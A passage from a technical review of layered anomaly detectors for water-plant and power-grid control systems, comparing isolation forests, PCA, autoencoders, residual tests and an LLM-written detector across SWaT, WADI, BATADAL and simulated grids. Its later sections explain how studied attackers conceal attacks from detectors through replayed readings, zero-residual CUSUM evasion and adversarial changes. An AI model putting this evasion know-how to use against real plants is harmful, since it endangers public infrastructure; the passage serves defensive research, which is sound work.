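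The random forest and the recurrent network still caught almost every malicious function code without having trained on any. Within one category, all three classifiers recognised unfamiliar attacks that reported absurd pressures, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, but did much worse on another whose false pressures mostly stayed within the normal range.

Combining these classifiers would not have restored the lost detection. On the same three attack categories, the detection rates of the random forest and the recurrent network both fell from over 90% to below 30%. The third classifier, a support vector machine, scored 8 to 20 percentage points higher on those categories, but it also lost most of its ability to detect them.

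Stacking can fail to help even on familiar attacks. In a later study, *Hybrid Ensemble Method for Detecting Cyber-Attacks in Water Distribution Systems*, Ahmed (2025) stacked a random forest, a recurrent network and XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. All three learned from labelled BATADAL data, in which 488 of 12,938 hours were under attack. The stack ranked the hours better than XGBoost alone (AUC 0.983 against 0.968), but its alarms were worse (F1 0.721 against 0.747). The recurrent network contributed little; its F1 was zero and its AUC was worse than random guessing.

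### Isolation forests and autoencoders on the same recordings

Most studies of isolation forests and autoencoders on these plants evaluate the two methods separately. Kravchik and Shabtai recommend running an autoencoder together with a convolutional network, but did not test the pair. *A Dual-Isolation-Forests-Based Attack Detection Framework for Industrial Control Systems* (Elnour, Meskin and colleagues, 2020) combines two isolation forests, one on the raw readings and the other on the same readings after PCA.

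The second forest uses PCA, which replaces the columns with weighted sums of them, so a single cut can separate rows by a combination of readings. If the PCA keeps the directions in which normal data barely vary, this forest can isolate contradictory readings in a few cuts, as a forest built on residuals can. Elnour and colleagues report better detection than previous methods on SWaT and WADI, but they give no separate result for either forest in their summary.

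Without tests of the combined detector, the next best evidence is how each method scores on its own, and those scores differ widely between papers. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares all three methods under one procedure, and its isolation forest ranks attacked readings in SWaT worse than random guessing would. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.96 for an isolation forest on SWaT.

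| Recording and measure | Source | Isolation forest | PCA | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, AUC | *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| SWaT, AUC | *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* | 0.96 | – | – |
| SWaT, F1 | *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| SWaT, F1 | Abshari and Sridhar | 0.85 | – | – |
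| SWaT, F1 | Kravchik and Shabtai | – | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WADI, AUC | *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| WADI, AUC | *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* | 0.73 | – | – |
| WADI, F1 | Kravchik and Shabtai | – | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The gap between F1 scores of 0.07 and 0.85 for the same method on the same plant reflects differences in data preparation, threshold and scoring. Kravchik and Shabtai, for example, used the test data to find and drop sensors whose normal behaviour had changed between the training and test periods, a known problem with SWaT. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

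Within each row, PCA and the autoencoder score similarly, as expected if most relationships between the sensors are linear. Kravchik and Shabtai give that explanation for SWaT, where PCA on short windows (0.88) beat their autoencoder, so layering the two probably adds little there. The isolation forest did far worse than both on SWaT and at least as well on WADI, so averaging the three scores could hurt detection on SWaT as much as it helped on WADI.

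The best hint that an isolation forest catches anomalies that deep detectors miss comes from WADI. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* sorts 56 WADI anomalies into 37 easy and 19 difficult ones. On the difficult ones, the forest had an AUC of 0.68, while the deep detectors scored between 0.30 and 0.33, meaning that they usually rated these anomalies as more normal than normal data. The paper describes such anomalies as easy to reconstruct but improbable. Reconstruction error is weak against them, as described earlier, but a forest does not share this weakness because it detects rare values. With only 19 difficult anomalies and no result for the two methods combined, this evidence is only a reason to test the combination.

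The ranking of newer detectors also differs between plants. Shi and colleagues scored five of them with a common residual measure. One was GeCo, which Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues designed, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, to produce alarms that operators can understand. It did best on SWaT, with an AUC of 0.89, but had an AUC of 0.68 on WADI. NSIBF, a neural model combined with Bayesian filtering, did best on WADI, with 0.89, and had 0.84 on SWaT. An operator who chose by the SWaT results would have picked the weaker of the two for WADI. Running both would guard against that mistake, but with the usual increase in false alarms. Shi and colleagues did not combine them.

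### Detectors written by language-model agents

Physical residual tests use relationships that learned detectors can miss, but someone has to write them for each plant. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, November 2026) uses a language-model agent to write them instead. The agent receives a description of the plant and normal data, but no attack data. It proposes physical relationships and checks how often each would raise a false alarm on held-out normal data. The finished detector runs without the language model.

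The resulting layered detector combines about twenty residuals, which test relations such as the balance of water in a tank or the pressure a pump should add at a given flow. It scales each residual so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour, then uses the largest as the anomaly score. The threshold is based on the values this maximum takes during normal operation, so running twenty tests does not multiply the false alarms.

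The agent's detector, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, reached an F1 of 0.88 on BATADAL's seven test attacks. PCA reached 0.50, an autoencoder 0.48 and an isolation forest 0.05, all with thresholds from normal data. The agent's detector, PCA and the autoencoder had similar precision but differed in how long their alarms lasted. The next table shows the share of each attack during which each detector was in alarm. It covers the four attacks in which false readings hid the effect and attack 14, which altered a tank level reading on its way to a controller.

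| Attack | Agent's detector | PCA | Autoencoder | Isolation forest | The last three under "any", at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 30% | 21% | 2% | 53% |
| 9 | 82% | 20% | 24% | 4% | 48% |
| 12 | 96% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 48% |
| 13 | 99% | 17% | 14% | 0% | 31% |
| 14 | 19% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 49% |

The last column adds the three shares together, which assumes that no two detectors were ever in alarm at the same time. Even in that best case, PCA, the autoencoder and the isolation forest together would have covered about half of each hidden attack or less. In practice, PCA and the autoencoder probably overlapped a good deal. Adding the other detectors to PCA would not have increased the number of attacks caught, because PCA alone raised an alarm at some point in all seven.

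Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of normal variation. Daily demand and pump switching change most readings a lot, so a moderate falsification is small by comparison, and a detector that learns the main patterns can miss it. Pressures at two neighbouring stations on one pipe normally agree closely, so comparing them makes the same falsification easier to detect. In attack 13, replayed readings from one station no longer matched live readings from the next.

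The margin over the older methods may be smaller than these figures suggest. On the same test attacks, Kravchik and Shabtai reported an F1 of 0.94 for their best autoencoder, which used the frequencies in the signals, and 0.92 for one that used the readings themselves. Simpler versions averaged between 0.86 and 0.89. Preparation and thresholds again seem to matter as much as the type of detector. The language model's training data may also have included material about BATADAL, a public competition. However, agents that were given only anonymous signal names and a one-sentence description still reached 0.86, while agents that had the full description but could not test their ideas on data scored 0.28 lower.

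Language models have so far worked poorly as the detector itself. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* reports a test on SWaT in which applying the model to the whole plant took more memory than a 96-gigabyte graphics processor had. On single stages, the model raised almost constant alarms, except in one stage where readings vary little.

 *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) concludes that these problems rule out practical use for monitoring a whole plant.

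### Attacks that were fixed before the detectors existed

The attacks in the SWaT, WADI and BATADAL recordings came before the detectors, and researchers studied them when they optimised weights, worked out cleaning steps and removed unstable sensors. In a working plant, an attacker may instead study the detector before attacking. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) makes a similar point about detector settings, which earlier work had derived from attack samples that a real plant may not have.

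Kravchik and Shabtai note that the SWaT attackers usually left the physical effects of their commands visible in the data. WADI's attackers concealed some of theirs. According to *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), three of the 15 WADI attacks are small injections that stay within one standard deviation of the normal noise. "Two or more" missed only 1 of the 14 attacks that Wolsing and colleagues count, so its alarms must have overlapped at least one of these three. Its alarms were so long, however, that the overlap may be luck.

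BATADAL's attackers replayed old readings to conceal what they were doing, but the simulation still left traces of the attacks. In one attack, a tank should have overflowed, yet the plant returned to its regular cycle as soon as the attack ended. Kravchik and Shabtai consider this unrealistic because the excess water would take time to clear.

The test sets also contain few attacks, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by 3 points on SWaT, 7 on WADI and 14 on BATADAL's test data. Using a detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks to predict future performance assumes that the next attacker will choose from the same list in the same proportions. "Any" caught 33 of 36 attacks on SWaT, or 92%, but it would catch none from an attacker who knew which three attacks all eight detectors had missed and used only those.

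## Evidence from simulated attacks on power grids

Unlike the water testbed recordings, simulated grids let researchers repeat an attack many times and set every detector to the same false-alarm rate. This makes simulation well suited to measuring what a second detector adds. However, some published gains from layering follow directly from the demand, meter noise or network traffic that the researchers chose to simulate.

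### Network traffic and physical residuals

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated three kinds of attack on the 14-bus grid. A structural attack disturbs the network traffic but leaves the readings physically consistent. A naive value attack changes the reported values without regard to the physics. The third kind is consistent false data injection. The researchers trained versions of a random forest on labelled examples of all three, using features of the network traffic, the physical residuals, or both. They set each version's threshold to flag about 5% of normal snapshots. The table gives detection rates averaged over 20 runs.

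| Features | Structural attack | Naive value attack | Consistent injection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% | 5.9% |
| Physical residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% | 6.2% |

A detection rate of 6% at a false-alarm rate of 6% is no better than raising alarms at random. With both sets of features, the forest detected every attack that it could detect with either set alone, but it still missed consistent injection, which changes neither the traffic nor the residuals. Combining the features did not weaken detection here because the other two attacks leave strong signals. The naive attack, for example, raised the typical size of the residuals about 17-fold.

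The attacks in the last column require accurate knowledge of the grid. When Hoque and colleagues varied how much of the injection the attacker could make consistent, detection first rose and then fell. Attackers with partial knowledge make large changes that don't quite fit together, and these were the easiest to detect. Attacks designed on the linear model failed against a nonlinear estimator unless the attacker knew at least half of the grid's layout.

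The network traffic in this test was simulated, but Hoque and colleagues also had real recordings of IEC-104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. They divided the traffic into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of them during attacks. They took the features from message headers, which show what devices communicate, how often and with what type of message, but not the values they report.

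| Attack | Windows | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking reports | 65 | 98% |
| Replaying old messages | 105 | 87% |
| Altering messages between two devices | 207 | 35% |
| Posing as a legitimate device | 148 | 32% |
| Changing a value | 112 | 11% |

The detector raised false alarms in 2.4% of normal windows, or about six times in an eight-hour shift, which Hoque and colleagues consider too many for a real control room. They also tried a model that scores how rare or new the commands in each window are. None of the attacks introduced a new type of command, and only the altered messages looked noticeably rarer than usual. A false value travels inside an ordinary message, so a better model of the headers wouldn't help detect it.

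In more than 90% of the windows the forest missed from the last three attacks, its confidence that the window was normal was below 0.7. Hoque and colleagues therefore suggest checking the physical readings for low-confidence windows. This would be less useful if many normal windows had equally low confidence, because those would need checking too.

### Gains that come from the data

A third dataset in the same study pairs real network traffic with real electrical measurements. It covers normal operation and five kinds of attack, cut into 1,529 half-second windows. The random forest's average F1 across the six classes was 0.77 with the electrical measurements alone, 0.85 with the traffic alone and 0.96 with both. The evidence for combining them is weaker than these scores suggest, because each class came from a separate recording session. The two most informative features were the number of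 packets and their total length, which may identify the session rather than the attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound.

Researchers can unintentionally build the gain from combining detection signals into a simulation. *RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) combined residual statistics from the 14-bus grid with one network feature, the rate at which commands are written to controllers. The AUC was 0.807 for the residual statistics alone, 0.675 for the network feature alone and 0.838 for both together. The simulation generated the network feature as a random number and shifted it upwards by about 0.7 standard deviations during an attack.

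The team's choice of a 0.7 standard deviation shift for the network feature is enough to predict the result. If normal and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width, the other signal's AUC of 0.807 corresponds to a shift of 1.23 standard deviations. For independent signals the squares of the shifts add up, so the combined shift is √(1.23² + 0.7²), or about 1.41, which gives an AUC of 0.84. With a shift of 2 for the network feature, the same calculation gives 0.95. The experiment confirms that logistic regression can combine two independent signals, but it can't show how much real network traffic would add. Kekatos and colleagues describe the benchmark as a proxy and don't claim that it validates a real deployment.

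### Tests for sudden changes and unusual patterns

Consistent injection evades every residual test on a single snapshot, but the false state it produces may still be unusual. Hoque and colleagues tested two ways to detect such a state on a nonlinear model of the 14-bus grid, with 72 readings and 27 unknowns. Their attack shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees and left J unchanged at 43.6.

The temporal test forecasts the next estimate of a voltage angle from its recent level and trend, then applies CUSUM to the forecast errors. It is weak against slow ramps because the forecast adapts to the false trend.

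The spatial test compares the whole estimated state with the patterns seen in normal operation. Suppose a grid has two unknown flows, and the second is normally about twice the first because demand in two towns rises and falls together. The physics allows any pair of values, so a consistent injection can report (12, 20) when the true flows are (10, 20). But normal states lie near the line (x, 2x), and (12, 20) is 1.8 away from it. That distance is the same however gradually the attacker changes the reported values. An attacker who reports (12, 24) stays on the line and evades the spatial test, but a sudden jump to that point would still trigger the temporal test.

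Hoque and colleagues used PCA to find the normal patterns, then applied CUSUM to the distance from those patterns. They kept 6 components for 27 unknowns, so the model also captured which physically possible states are common, information that the residuals don't contain. With one component per unknown, PCA would largely repeat the residual test. Results were similar with 4 to 20 components. With 3 or fewer, the model was too crude to describe normal demand, and with all 27 it accepted every state.

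To combine the tests, Hoque and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale and took the larger. They set each test, and the combination, to raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal runs. On the 118-bus grid a run was 40 estimates long, so that is roughly one false alarm per 800 estimates. If the control centre computed one estimate a minute, it would get nearly two false alarms a day.

The next table gives the share of 50 simulated attacks detected at each speed.

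| Grid | Change per step | Temporal | Spatial | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 buses | 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 buses | 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 118 buses | 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 118 buses | 0.05° | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 118 buses | 0.02° | 14% | 48% | 40% |

On the smaller grid, the spatial test detected every ramp, including those that the temporal test nearly always missed. A ramp's speed still matters because it determines how large the error is when the run ends. At 0.02 degrees per step, the error reached about 0.46 degrees, which is above the roughly 0.36 degrees at which a single snapshot's distance from normal patterns becomes clearly abnormal. A ramp half as fast would have reached only 0.23 degrees and might have gone undetected.

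The spatial test detected a constant error of 0.25 degrees every time, but an error of 0.10 degrees only half the time. The residual tests completely missed a 4-degree error, so the spatial test greatly reduces the error an attacker can introduce unnoticed.

The spatial test was weaker on the larger grid. A calculation that assumed Gaussian noise had predicted near-certain detection at 0.02 degrees per step, but the detection rate in the full simulation was 48%. The likely reason is that estimates on the larger grid are noisier, so an error has to grow larger before the test can detect it. Hoque and colleagues haven't yet measured how large the error has to be.

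Normal demand in these simulations followed a slow cycle with random fluctuations at each bus. A real grid also has holidays, outages and factories that start up at odd hours, which could push the state away from its usual patterns even when there is no attack. The measured false-alarm rates therefore apply only to the simulated demand.

### Why the combination fell below its better member

At the slowest speed on the 118-bus grid, the spatial test caught 24 of 50 attacks, but the combination caught 20. The combination caught fewer because each test needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-alarm rate near 5%. With both original thresholds, the combination would have raised an alarm whenever either test did, so it would have caught at least 24.

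The false alarms support the same conclusion. On 90 normal runs, the temporal test alone raised six false alarms, the spatial test alone raised one, and the combination raised five. The combination would have raised at least six with the original thresholds.

The bell-curve calculation used earlier for three detectors predicts a drop of about this size. If each test gets half of the 5% allowance, the spatial test's detection rate falls from 48% to 36% and the temporal test's from 14% to 8%. Assuming the tests detect attacks independently, the combination catches 41%, close to the 40% observed. For the constant error of 0.10 degrees on the 14-bus grid, where the spatial test caught 50% and the temporal test 8%, the calculation gives 40% for the combination, compared with 42% observed. The close agreement is partly luck, because each result comes from only 50 trials and the false-alarm rates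 on the larger grid missed their target.

In both cases, the temporal test used half the false-alarm allowance and added few detections. If each test had caught 48% on its own, the same calculation would give 59% for the combination.

An unequal split would avoid most of the loss. If the spatial test gets 4.5% of the allowance and the temporal test 0.5%, the calculated combined detection rate is 47%, almost as high as with the spatial test alone. The operator would still have a temporal test for large, sudden jumps, which should exceed even a strict threshold. But to choose this split, the operator must know in advance which test is better against the attacks that matter.

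The ramp and constant-error experiments were also unlikely to show a benefit from the temporal test, because every attack in them changed a single angle. Hoque and colleagues calculate that, on average, 88% of the squared size of such a change falls outside the normal patterns, and that the share is at least 63% for every angle. The spatial test is therefore well suited to these attacks, and it did at least as well as the temporal test at every speed.

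The temporal test should work better than the spatial test when an attacker moves many angles together in a normal pattern, as with the flows (12, 24), but quickly. Hoque and colleagues leave attackers who follow the normal patterns to future work. They argue plausibly that each test makes up for the other's weaknesses, but their results support only the spatial test's advantage against slow ramps.

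### Readings with too little noise

An attacker who doesn't know the grid's equations but has recordings of its readings can train a neural network on those recordings and replace the real readings with the network's output. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the lower limit on J described earlier, found that these fake readings are often too clean.

This happens because a network that minimises squared error produces the average reading for a given operating condition. It can learn how flow depends on demand, but it can't predict the random noise in each meter, so it leaves much of that noise out. In the three-meter example, a generated set of readings might be exactly (10.0, 10.0, 20.0). J is then 0, so the standard test accepts the readings.

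The two-sided test raises an alarm when J falls in the highest or lowest 2.5% of normal values. The test works much better on a grid with many surplus readings. Suppose a generator reproduces noise with only 30% of the normal standard deviation. With three meters and two degrees of freedom, J would fall below the lower limit of 0.05 only a quarter of the time, because normal values of J are often close to zero too. With the 41 degrees of freedom in the simulated 14-bus grid, J would average 3.7, while 95% of normal values lie between 25.0 and 59.7.

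Liu and colleagues tested three generative neural networks on two grids. The first produced a full set of readings from a few of them, the second was an autoencoder, and the third combined an autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other.

| Grid | Generator | Median J, normal | Median J, attacked | Standard test detects | Two-sided test detects |
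|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Completion network | 40.2 | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| 14 buses | Autoencoder | 40.2 | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| 14 buses | Autoencoder with GAN | 40.2 | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
| 118 buses | Completion network | 354.7 | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
| 118 buses | Autoencoder | 354.7 | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
| 118 buses | Autoencoder with GAN | 354.7 | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

Both tests raised false alarms on about 4% of normal snapshots. The two-sided test is a form of layering, since it applies an upper and a lower limit to a single number under the "any" rule. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the standard test's (59.7 instead of 56.9 on the 14-bus grid), but it caught nearly all of the attacks that the standard test missed. It needs no extra sensors, no examples of attacks and almost no computation.

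Training the generator less does not reliably get attacks past the two-sided test. Early in training, the generator's errors are large and J is too high. Later, J falls through the normal range and ends up too low. On the 14-bus grid, the two-sided test caught at least 61% of the attacks at every stage that Liu and colleagues examined. Once the standard test's detection rate had fallen to 6% or less, the two-sided test caught at least 73%.

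How well the two-sided test works depends on the noise in the real meters. When Liu and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with other distributions, or with noise correlated between meters, it caught between 70% and 88% of the autoencoder attacks. They had set its limits using normal data with the same kind of noise, so its false-alarm rate stayed near 5%. The standard test, with its textbook threshold, gave false alarms on 22% of normal snapshots when the noise was correlated.

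A follow-up, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), examined what happens when operators switch lines in or out. With Gaussian noise, the distribution of J without an attack depends on the number of surplus readings, not on the layout of the grid. A classifier that used only J had an F1 of 0.995 on the 14-bus layout it was trained on and 0.994 on others. One that used the raw readings fell from 0.750 to zero. The two-sided test with textbook limits, which needs no training, reached 0.971.

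Correlated noise was again the weak point, with an F1 of about 0.64. If half of the test snapshots were attacked and the false-alarm rate was near 5%, the test caught only about half of the attacks.

In the follow-up, false readings changed the estimated flow on the most affected line of the 14-bus grid by a median of 4.9 megawatts, or about 16%, compared with 0.3 megawatts in normal operation. That is large enough to matter, but the error arose because the models that generated the false readings were trained to imitate real ones and did so imperfectly. The experiments don't show that an attacker could use this method to push a flow to a chosen value.

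Neither study covers attackers who adapt to the two-sided test. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude them, leaving attackers who restore normal noise to future work. As the theory showed, a consistent injection added to real readings keeps their real noise, so the lower limit doesn't help detect it. The physically consistent attacks that Xiao and Weng simulated may also keep enough noise to pass the lower limit, but their tests checked only whether J was too high.

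### Why outlier detectors accept clean residuals

Liu and colleagues found that three general-purpose anomaly detectors rarely flagged attacks that produced unusually small residuals. They trained each detector on the full list of normal residuals and set it to flag about 5% of normal snapshots. The isolation forest caught at most 0.5% of the attacks. An autoencoder and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, caught at most 6%.

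The isolation forest did worse than random alarms because it gave the attacks lower anomaly scores than most normal data. Normal residuals in each column scatter around zero, so a row of residuals close to zero in every column takes many random cuts to isolate.

A list of residuals as close to zero as those from the completion network's attacks is very rare in normal operation. If each residual is measured in units of its meter's noise, √J is the distance of the whole list from zero. For the 14-bus grid, this distance is normally about 6.3 and varies by only about 0.7, so normal data form a shell with an empty centre, like the ring on which Marteau and colleagues showed the isolation forest's blind spot. The completion network's attacks typically lie inside the shell, at a distance of 2.8.

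The other two detectors fail for similar reasons. A boundary drawn around the shell also encloses its centre. An autoencoder cannot compress random noise well, so for many residuals its best output is close to their average of zero. Its reconstruction error is then roughly the size of the residuals, so clean readings, which have small residuals, get a low score.

Adding any of these detectors to the standard residual test would do little to help detect generated readings, because all of them mainly flag residuals that are too large. Each one would still use part of the false-alarm allowance.

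The residuals do contain the information needed to detect the attacks. A support vector machine trained on 100 normal and 100 attacked examples reached an F1 of at least 0.98 for every generator and grid, but its training and test data contained the same kind of attack. Classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary consistent injections did poorly on generated readings. One neural network had an F1 of at least 0.99 on the kind of attack in its training data, but zero on generated readings for all six combinations of generator and grid.

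A simpler remedy may be to give the isolation forest J alone instead of the separate residuals. An unusually low J lies at the edge of the normal data, where a forest gives high scores. The forest would then probably detect most of what the two-sided test detects, but little else.

Isolation forests do respond to cruder attacks on the same grid. When Kekatos and colleagues added independent errors averaging two standard deviations of the noise to two random buses, a forest reached an AUC of 0.75. Logistic regression on residual statistics, trained on labelled attacks, reached 0.82.

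### Checking loops and small errors

Another way to layer detectors is to give each one a different part of the grid. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the closed loops that transmission lines form. Suppose three identical lines connect substations A, B and C. If 30 megawatts flow from A to B and 20 from B to C, then 50 must flow from A to C under the linear model. A false reading of 40 on the line from A to B would create a mismatch of 10 megawatts.

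The operator has to know which lines form each loop, but the detector learns the exact relation from recorded data. Each loop has its own check, and the system combines the checks by taking the square root of the sum of their squared scores. In simulations, the combined score worked over a much wider range of attack strengths and noise levels than any single loop's score. The next table gives F1 scores for detecting false readings produced with an autoencoder.

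| Grid | Residual test | Isolation forest | Forecasting network | Combined loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 30 buses | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 57 buses | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 118 buses | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The isolation forest did poorly on every grid. The loop detector did poorly on the smallest grid but almost perfectly on the two largest, which Li and colleagues attribute to the larger grids having more loops.

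The large gap between the loop detector and the residual test is surprising, because a residual test with an accurate model responds to violations of the same physical relations. Much of the difference may come from the thresholds. The residual test used a fixed chi-square limit, while the loop detector's threshold is the value that best divides the scores under examination into low and high groups. This method works well when the data contain an attack, but on a day without one it would still divide the scores and raise alarms on some normal readings.

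The loop detector also can't detect an exactly consistent injection, because the false flows satisfy every loop relation. It caught these attacks because the autoencoder had learned the grid imperfectly.

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines small false readings that stay within the meter noise. These can still shift the estimate of a grid's state by more than 5%, because some changes in the state barely affect any meter. Their detector learns the main patterns in recent readings and measures what those patterns do not explain. An isolation forest failed on all four grids. An autoencoder gave no response on the 14-bus grid but did better on the larger ones. Its accuracy fell at every size on nonlinear versions of the grids.

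Results like these depend heavily on the noise level researchers choose. The new detector worked up to a noise level of about 0.01 in the grid's standard units. Above that level, normal variation hid the attacks from every method tested. The main experiments used 0.005, while the loop study, by mostly the same team, used 0.02.

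## Evidence from attackers who adapt to the detector

In 2019, three research groups tried to hide attacks on water plants from neural-network detectors. Two hid most of the attacks the detectors had been catching. The third found that an attacker could avoid the alarm only by not causing physical damage. The groups used a few public datasets, and much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about which data the attacker can change.

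### Two successes and a failure

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a recurrent network that forecasts the next SWaT readings and sums its forecast errors over ten steps, much as CUSUM does. Their attacker knows the network and its thresholds, can predict how the plant will behave apart from sensor noise, and controls what some sensors report to the detector. When the detector monitored 12 flow and level sensors, it caught 24 of 34 attacks (SWaT's 36, with two back-to-back pairs merged). After the attacker altered an average of 2.87 sensors per attack, the detector caught only one of those 24. When it also monitored pumps and valves, for 26 signals in total, it caught 29 attacks, but only two of those after the attacker altered an average of 3.74 signals per attack.

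In the 12-sensor test, hiding an attack that had raised alarms on fewer than six sensors required altering 1.4 sensors on average, compared with 5.6 for the other attacks. A layer that makes an attack show up on more sensors may therefore force the attacker to alter more of them, even if it doesn't stop the attack.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked an autoencoder by rewriting readings on their way from the controllers to the control room. They considered one attacker who knows the detector completely and another who knows only its general type and has a recording of normal operation. The next table gives the share of attacked readings that the autoencoder detected. Its false-alarm rate before concealment was about 1% of readings.

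| Attacker | Readings the attacker can change | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 60% | 68% |
| Replays old data | All | 0% | 7% |
| Knows the detector | All | 14% | 7% |
| Has only normal data | All | 14% | 31% |
| Replays old data | One controller's | 36% | 64% |
| Knows the detector | One controller's | 34% | 12% |
| Has only normal data | One controller's | 34% | 36% |
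| Has normal data from that controller only | One controller's | 39% | 45% |

An attacker who can change every reading hardly needs to know how the detector works, because replayed normal data look normal. In a further test on BATADAL, replaying only some readings raised the detection rate above 60% unless the attacker replaced about 40 of the 43, because the old values contradicted the live ones. Knowledge of the detector helped most on WADI, when the attacker controlled few sensors.

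Erba and colleagues also ran the attacks live on the WADI testbed, with an attacker who could change every reading. The autoencoder detected four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were.

Kravchik and Shabtai reached the opposite result with convolutional networks and autoencoders on SWaT. Their attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights. They took 18 recorded attacks that used false sensor readings and tried to alter those readings to evade detection. In one attack, a falsely high tank level makes the plant drain the tank. They could hide this attack from a detector that monitored only that level. When the detector monitored one more signal, the readings that evaded it no longer caused the tank to drain. With a tight limit on the size of the alterations, every attempt failed. They don't give detection rates before and after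 the alterations, so their result can't be placed in the table above.

### Who receives the false readings

In the first two studies, the attacker damages the plant and deceives the detector by separate routes. For example, the attacker might switch on a pump with a false command and also send the control room a false but plausible tank level. The false level doesn't have to cause the damage, so the attacker can choose any value the detector accepts.

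Kravchik and Shabtai assume that the controller and the detector receive the same false readings. To drain the tank, the attacker must report a level higher than the true one, because the true level would make the controller stop the pump. But if the detector also receives the flows in and out of the tank, the true level fits those flows best. The attacker therefore needs a reading that is high enough to keep the pump running but close enough to the true level to fit the flows.

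Zizzo and colleagues point to the same difference when they compare their attacker with Kravchik and Shabtai's. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) likewise notes that both successful studies assume an attacker who can rewrite reported values. It describes a different attack that alters only the arrival times of network messages. Authenticating the values would block the rewriting but would not by itself prevent such delays.

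Which assumption is more realistic depends on the plant. Kravchik and Shabtai argue that remote sensors are easier to reach than the network inside a guarded control centre, whereas Erba and colleagues argue that decades-old devices often support neither authentication nor encryption, so an attacker with network access can change what the control room receives. Operators can make the attack harder by having the detector read the same signal as the controller instead of the historian's copy.

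An attacker can sometimes evade detection even when the controller and the detector receive the same false readings. *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures* (Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou, 2019) shows this for a CUSUM test on the level of one SWaT tank. The attacker uses a model of the plant to estimate what the detector will predict, but doesn't need to know its alarm threshold. The attack keeps every residual below the amount that CUSUM subtracts at each step, so the running total stays at zero while the tank overflows.

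This attack probably succeeded where Kravchik and Shabtai's failed because it was slow. Small errors accumulate in a tank, as CUSUM theory predicts, so no single reading has to be far wrong. Kravchik and Shabtai modified recorded attacks, many of them abrupt, and had no plant on which to test the physical effect. They acknowledge that other attacks might evade their detectors.

### Training a classifier on the new attack

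Ghaeini and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called the Stateful Detector. It gives a random forest the pump and valve commands, the reported level, the predicted level and the residual, along with sums calculated over the last two minutes. One sum measures how much the level has moved, and another measures how large the residuals have been. The forest learns from labelled examples of normal operation and of the zero-residual attack.

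The Stateful Detector, which uses a forest classifier, caught 99.6% of the attacked readings, while the CUSUM test caught none of them. It raised false alarms on 0.04% of normal readings, or about 35 a day at one reading a second. A support vector machine with the same features caught only 15% of the attacked readings. When the team added noise to the readings, the share that the forest missed rose from 0.4% to at most 4.5%.

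These results show that the zero-residual attack leaves traces outside the residual. They are weaker evidence that the forest would detect a new attack, because it was trained and tested on the same attack, and a random split of the recording puts neighbouring, nearly identical seconds into both the training and test sets. Ghaeini and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the forest and adapts to it.

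### Evading a classifier on a power grid

Hoque and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to a random forest. The first target was the forest that combines electrical measurements and network traffic to distinguish normal operation from five kinds of attack. Each attacker could change an input by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. The next table gives the macro-F1, the F1 averaged over the six classes. Retraining means adding altered examples to the training data.

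| Attacker | Inputs changed | Original forest | Retrained forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.96 | – |
| Makes random changes | Measurements | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Designs the changes on a neural network | Measurements | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Tests the changes on the forest itself | Measurements | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Tests the changes on the forest itself | Measurements and traffic | 0.34 | 0.55 |

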